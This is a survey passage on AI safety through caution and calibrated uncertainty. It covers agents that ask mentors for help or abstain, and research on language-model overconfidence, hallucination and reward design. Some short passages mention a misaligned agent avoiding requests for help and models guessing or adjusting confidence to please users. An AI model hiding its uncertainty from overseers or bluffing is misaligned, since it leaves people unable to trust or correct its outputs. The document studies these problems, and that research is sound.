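In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that many safety failures have this form, and that training alone cannot prevent all of them. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table. If a vase is in the way, the training data don't determine whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but they cannot anticipate every object, and the world keeps changing. Constant human supervision would be too slow and expensive, and an AI supervisor could misgeneralise too. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise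 when they are uncertain and ask for help.

The threshold changes if the predictor can ask a person who always gives the right answer, with a penalty of $k$ per request. Asking then earns $1-k$, which is better than answering whenever $p<1-k/5$. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 0.9. The ERM predictor asks when the features conflict and earns 0.65 per case in the pool, but it loses 0.48 per case at test because it doesn't ask when the features agree. With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold is 0.96, so the predictor always asks and earns 0.8 per case in both settings.

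Plaut and his collaborators tested requests for help in CoinRun. At each step the agent either continues or asks for help, and once it asks, a mentor controls the rest of the level. In one of the two most successful methods, the agent asks when the probability of its preferred action falls below a threshold. In the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so it is more likely to have asked the longer it has been on a level. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including one based on an ensemble, did no better than asking for help on randomly chosen levels. The team suspects that moving one small object is a subtler change than those the detectors were designed for.

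Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. Asking for help at random steps also benefits from the game's design, because an agent that reaches the wall without the coin is unharmed and still has time to ask. This method would fail if reaching the wrong goal killed the agent.

### Guarantees for cautious agents

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try many actions and learn from the results, which assumes that an agent can recover from its errors. Plaut illustrates the problem with two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them has no safe way to tell them apart.

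Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can learn to approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some errors are irreparable. Both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, an agent might ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

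The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when its situation is too far from any it has seen. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity exactly, which Plaut considers unrealistic. Similarity also depends on how one describes a situation. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm would be close in size but should not count as similar.

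The two-feature example violates these assumptions. Its test inputs all look familiar, so an agent that measures distance from past inputs would not ask for help, even though the correct response to them has changed.

Liaw and Plaut also prove a result for agents without a mentor. At each step the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which earns 0. When it abstains, it does not learn what the policy would have earned. The proof assumes that situations are independent draws from one distribution, that the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and that the reward cannot change too fast with distance from that situation. If the reward there is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is at least 0 at a distance of 0.5, but could be −5 at a distance of 3. The agent explores nearby situations first, stops using its policy in regions where it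 performs badly, and abstains in very distant ones. Its average loss relative to the best possible choices tends to zero.

Plaut also reports a test of caution in language models that use tools such as web browsers. The team gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and told them they could quit. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. A language model assigned the scores. The team did not test a prompt that mentioned safety without the option to quit, so the improvement may come partly from drawing attention to safety.

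These methods depend on the agent reporting its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one with goals its designers did not intend, would probably avoid asking for help. He proposes his approach as part of training, where an agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask, not as a way to catch misaligned agents later.

### Uncertainty about learned human values

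An AI system might also learn a model of what people value and use it to score possible plans. Such scores are least reliable for plans unlike any that people have rated. The system could use estimates of each score's uncertainty to decide which plans to show to people and which not to pursue.

Calibrated uncertainty estimates could also correct the error that comes from choosing the plan with the highest score. If 100 plans are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by about 2.5 on average. Now suppose the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, and both values and errors are normally distributed. A plan that scores 3 above average then has an expected value only 1.5 above average. If the plan is unfamiliar and its error has a standard deviation of 3, its expected value is only 0.3 above average. A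 system that ignored this difference would tend to choose plans with the least reliable scores.

The usual uncertainty estimates may be low even when the system is wrong. The spread of an ensemble measures how much models trained by the same procedure disagree. If the people who rated the training examples were all impressed by plans that only looked good, the models could agree on the same mistake. Nobody has a set of correct labels for human values to check calibration against. A search for high scores can also find plans for which the system wrongly reports low uncertainty, especially if the score and the uncertainty come from the same output.

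### Whether capable agents would correct themselves

Some AI safety researchers worry that early, powerful AI systems will be overconfident about matters such as whether a more capable successor is safe, and could therefore cause a disaster without intending harm. Others reply that a system able to build such a successor must be good at learning from mistakes. It would detect that it was wrong more often than it predicted, and could correct this by lowering its confidence. They therefore think a system that succeeds at many difficult tasks is unlikely to be generally overconfident.

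One answer is that a system can be well calibrated where it gets quick feedback and overconfident where outcomes are difficult or slow to check, as with the safety of a new AI system. The first systems capable of serious harm may also learn from mistakes less efficiently than people do, and developers do not always make even easy corrections. People who doubt the danger accept that predictions may be poor where data are scarce, but distinguish this from general overconfidence. An overconfident system would also tend to fail at its own plans, which might give people a warning before it could do greater damage.

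The two-feature example supports part of each position. Lowering confidence across the board does not repair the ERM predictor, but feedback on its answers quickly reveals the error. If its confidence of 0.944 were correct, the predictor would make three or more errors in four answers less than one time in a thousand. At test, it does so 74% of the time. An agent that sees these outcomes can correct itself after a few answers, losing an average of 2.75 per answer until then. If outcomes take years to appear, or if the first error cannot be undone, the agent has to be cautious before it has this evidence.

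## Language models outside their training tasks

A language model is first trained by ERM as a classifier that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, with log loss averaged over an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Log loss is a proper score, so a base model's token probabilities should be calibrated on text like its training text. Developers then train the base model further, for example to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, or solve problems correctly. The usual rewards in this post-training are not proper scores, so there is no longer a reason to expect calibration.

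### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is token probability. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to the letter of its answer. The second measure is stated confidence, a number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. The third is agreement, the share of responses that give the most common answer when the model is asked the same question many times with random sampling. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", count as the same answer.

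Pretraining directly optimises only token probabilities, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why the rate at which a model's sampled answers agree in meaning can also be calibrated. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every sentence with that meaning would reduce the log loss. Błasiok and colleagues' argument implies that a well-trained model should already have made such an easy adjustment.

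A language model writes one token at a time, however, so it can make this adjustment only if it can predict the meaning of its answer before it starts writing. That is plausible for a short answer, but much harder if the answer depends on a long calculation the model has yet to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such adjustments, and support the rest of the argument with proofs of weaker claims and with experiments. On four datasets, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models that reasoned step by step or had been instruction-tuned were not.

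### How post-training changes confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same flaw as absolute error. Suppose three possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, and the model gives them with probabilities $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The expected reward is

$$0.6\,s_1+0.3\,s_2+0.1\,s_3,$$

which is highest at $s_1=1$. A model that sampled its answers in the calibrated proportions would earn 0.46, while one that always gave the first answer would earn 0.60. Training therefore pushes the token probability and the agreement towards 1, although the answer is right only 60% of the time. This reward has no effect on stated confidence unless the developers score that as well.

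Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the probabilities of all four options. With the same plain prompt, average ECE was 6% for the base models and 19% for the tuned models. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see raised the tuned models' ECE to 22%. Accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 73% for the tuned models in chat format, so comparing accuracy alone would have favoured the worst-calibrated setting.

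The base models' stated confidence was much less well calibrated than their token probabilities. When asked for a percentage for each option in turn, the base models had an average ECE of 39%, compared with 61% for the tuned models in chat format. Only one option in four is right, so answering 100% every time would give an ECE of 75%. Calibrated token probabilities therefore do not imply calibrated stated confidence, even before post-training.

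### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a two-part explanation for hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. The first part concerns pretraining. They turn the language model into a classifier that labels a response valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and test it on a mixture of half valid responses and half random errors. If there are $|V|$ valid responses and $|E|$ plausible errors, and the threshold is $1/|E|$, then

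$$\text{error rate of generated text}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{error rate of the classifier}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model and the training text produce responses above the threshold. If $\delta$ were not zero, raising or lowering the probability of all those responses together would reduce the log loss, so pretraining should make $\delta$ small.

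When asked for the birthday of someone absent from the training text, a model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test mixture. No response exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364 = 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

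The probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated. The model makes a false statement because it has to write one date, and the reader cannot see that date's probability. Repeated sampling would reveal the uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. It estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared there. For facts with no pattern, the error rate is at least about the singleton rate when $\delta$ is small. The exact bound subtracts a term for sample size. With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

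A model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not produce this behaviour because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

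They propose adding the abstention rule to the instructions of existing benchmarks, including the confidence threshold $t$ and the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Testers could then vary $t$ and check whether a model abstains when it should, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

### Replies to the argument

The pretraining bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that distribution. They also acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") leave out the seriousness of errors and other ways of expressing doubt.

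*Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the bound builds. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version avoids this by defining errors separately from the training text.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the argument about grading and adds that post-training can also lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. But benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, although most benchmarks still graded answers in the old way. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could give its best guess, add that it is only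 30% sure, and lose no points.

Explicit targets would remove the reward for guessing, but a model still needs accurate probabilities to follow them. The ERM predictor in the two-feature example does not have accurate probabilities at test time.

### Rewarding calibrated statements

Developers can instead make the reward a proper score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

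$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. This is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting the true probability. Log loss would not work here, because an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

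The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs, and the team had removed some of the relevant ones. They then tested the model on six other question sets on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
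| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the second row has an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, almost the same as a model that always claimed to be certain. Its confidence did not separate right from wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.50. The Brier reward corrected this on HotpotQA, but the ECE on the other tasks was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training task is often still high, and that the model can give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

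Changing the reward improved calibration on the other tasks more than changing the prompt did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, while the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.26 without such analysis.

Training may also explore too few confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that the update for each value is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. If a model outputs "95%" in 90 of 100 attempts and "40%" in one, the update for "40%" is small even where that value is right. After such training, mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, two sets of mathematics problems, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. Starting from a model fine-tuned on suitable confidence statements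 improved calibration for all five training methods compared.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence twice. The model makes the first statement before any reasoning, and the target is the share of attempts at that question that succeed. It makes the second after answering, and the target is whether that answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other two. Training rewards correct answers and applies a Brier penalty to both confidence statements.

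The team trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model could solve each problem between 0% and 70% of the time. The team tested the trained models on new problems of the same kind and on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (both factual questions). The table gives the ECE of the second statement. "Best single statement" is the lowest ECE among four methods that train one statement, including the team's reimplementation of Damani and colleagues' method in a common setup.

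| Model and test | CALIBER's accuracy | Correctness reward | Best single statement | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Big-Math | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 |
| 30B, Big-Math | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
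| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in every row but the last. Finlay and colleagues warn that the SimpleQA results should be interpreted separately, because all methods were right only about 5% of the time and the calibration figures depend on relatively few correct answers. Even so, the overconfidence on SimpleQA is large. If the 7B model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 35%. Stating zero confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.05, which is better than CALIBER's 0.163.

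The other two sets also show the difference between calibration and useful confidence. On GPQA, giving every answer a confidence equal to the 7B model's accuracy would have scored 0.236, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.246. Nobody would know that accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows that the model's confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, CALIBER scored 0.173, much better than the 0.233 for constant confidence.

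The team exchanged the two targets to test whether they matter. On the three new sets, the ECE rose for both models (for example, from 0.025 to 0.143 for the 30B model on GPQA). On Big-Math, the 7B model's ECE was slightly lower with the exchanged targets (0.024 instead of 0.028), so results on the training task would not have shown the advantage of the original targets. The team suggests that the first statement teaches the model to recognise hard questions from their subject or format, but has not tested this explanation directly.

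A proper reward applies only to the training tasks. In the two-feature example, a model trained for correctness on the pool would always give the answer that colour indicates, with a token probability of 1. Its ECE would be 0.15 in the pool and 0.90 at test. Adding the Brier term would teach it to state 0.944 and 0.654, as the ERM predictor does, and its test ECE would be the same as that predictor's, 0.641.

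### What counts as out-of-distribution

In these experiments, "out-of-distribution" means different from the questions used in reinforcement learning. The pretraining data may still have included the same facts, or even the same questions. When a model trained on mathematics is tested on trivia, the questions therefore fall outside the data used to train its confidence statements, but not necessarily outside the data from which it learned the answers.

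Outsiders usually can't tell whether a task falls outside a model's training data because developers rarely publish the training text. Even if they could find a topic in the text, that would not show that the model is calibrated on it. A model can be calibrated on the whole collection because errors in different parts cancel, as they can when data from several hospitals are pooled. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that no easy adjustment would improve the model on each test set separately. They consider this plausible if each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. A rare subject may not meet that condition, even if the model was trained on it.

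Familiar wording is also a poor guide to whether a question is likely in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Every word in the question is common, but the question itself may be unlikely in the training text and so lead some models to a wrong answer. A tester can at least define a shift relative to known data, such as the labelled examples for one task.

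### An output layer that measures distance

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this for classifiers built on language models. The method keeps the language model fixed, trains a small network on its internal features, and replaces the softmax with

$$P(i)=\frac{(2+q)^{\,d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d z_c}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The value $q$ is the number of consecutive training examples, starting with the one nearest the new input, that the model classifies correctly and assigns to the same class as the new input. The value $d$ is close to 1 near the training data and falls to 0 when the nearest training example is further away than any distance seen in held-out data.

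With logits of 2 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. The new layer gives it 0.9996 if $q=50$ and $d=1$, 0.80 if $q=0$ and $d=1$, and 0.69 if $q=50$ and $d=0.1$. At $d=0$, both classes get 0.5 however large the logits are, which prevents the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

Schmaltz trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on social media posts. The full method returns a prediction only if both the new probability and a score based on $q$ pass cutoffs chosen for 95% accuracy. The table gives results for classifiers built on Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

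| Method | Reviews answered | Accuracy | Posts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own probabilities | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Small network with softmax | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% |
| Bayesian last layer | 82% | 99% | 7% | 94% |
| New output layer | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |

The new layer avoided the errors by rejecting nearly all of the 4,750 posts, so its perfect accuracy was measured on only about 1% of them. With Mixtral, a larger model, it answered 2% of the posts at 95% accuracy, while a Bayesian last layer answered 12% at 96%. But Schmaltz also requires 95% accuracy for each predicted label, and only 79% of the Bayesian layer's negative answers were right. On a fact-checking task, the new method found no acceptable cutoff for Mixtral and rejected every case.

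The method covers classification, not free text, and Schmaltz notes that a change in the relation between input and label requires outside information. In the two-feature example, every test input exactly matches inputs in the training pool, so its distance from them is zero. The labels of those training examples support predicting from colour, and the confidence stays high.

### Cues that raise confidence without accuracy

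Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that superficial cues in a prompt can change a model's confidence. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. This placement did not affect whether the answer was correct, but average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how the team measured confidence.

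They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the ECE on average, but the test favours any method that lowers confidence, because three of the four proposed answers to each question were wrong. The experiment also does not show what causes the effect. For the cause to be a spurious correlation, the cue must have predicted correctness during training, and the team did not test that.

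*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports a similar effect of surrounding text. When researchers asked models to state their confidence in partly finished solutions, the same solutions received higher confidence on average with additional context than without it. Wording also affects models' answers, and post-training may increase this effect. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), answers from Llama 2's chat version varied more between paraphrases of a question than answers from its base version.

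Misleading information differs from the other cues because it can change the answer itself. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared answers given with correct context, incorrect context and no context. The context changed both whether the answers were correct and how confident the model was, and incorrect context could produce confident errors.

Evidence about phrases in a model's own reasoning is weaker. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) found phrases that were associated with higher confidence but not with accuracy, such as "looking options" in one model. They then told nine models to avoid the five phrases most associated with confidence, and reported better calibration without a loss of performance. Their table does not fully support this. For one model, the ECE fell from 0.245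 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25% and the Brier score worsened. Telling models to use the phrases should have raised the ECE, but it lowered it for five of the nine.
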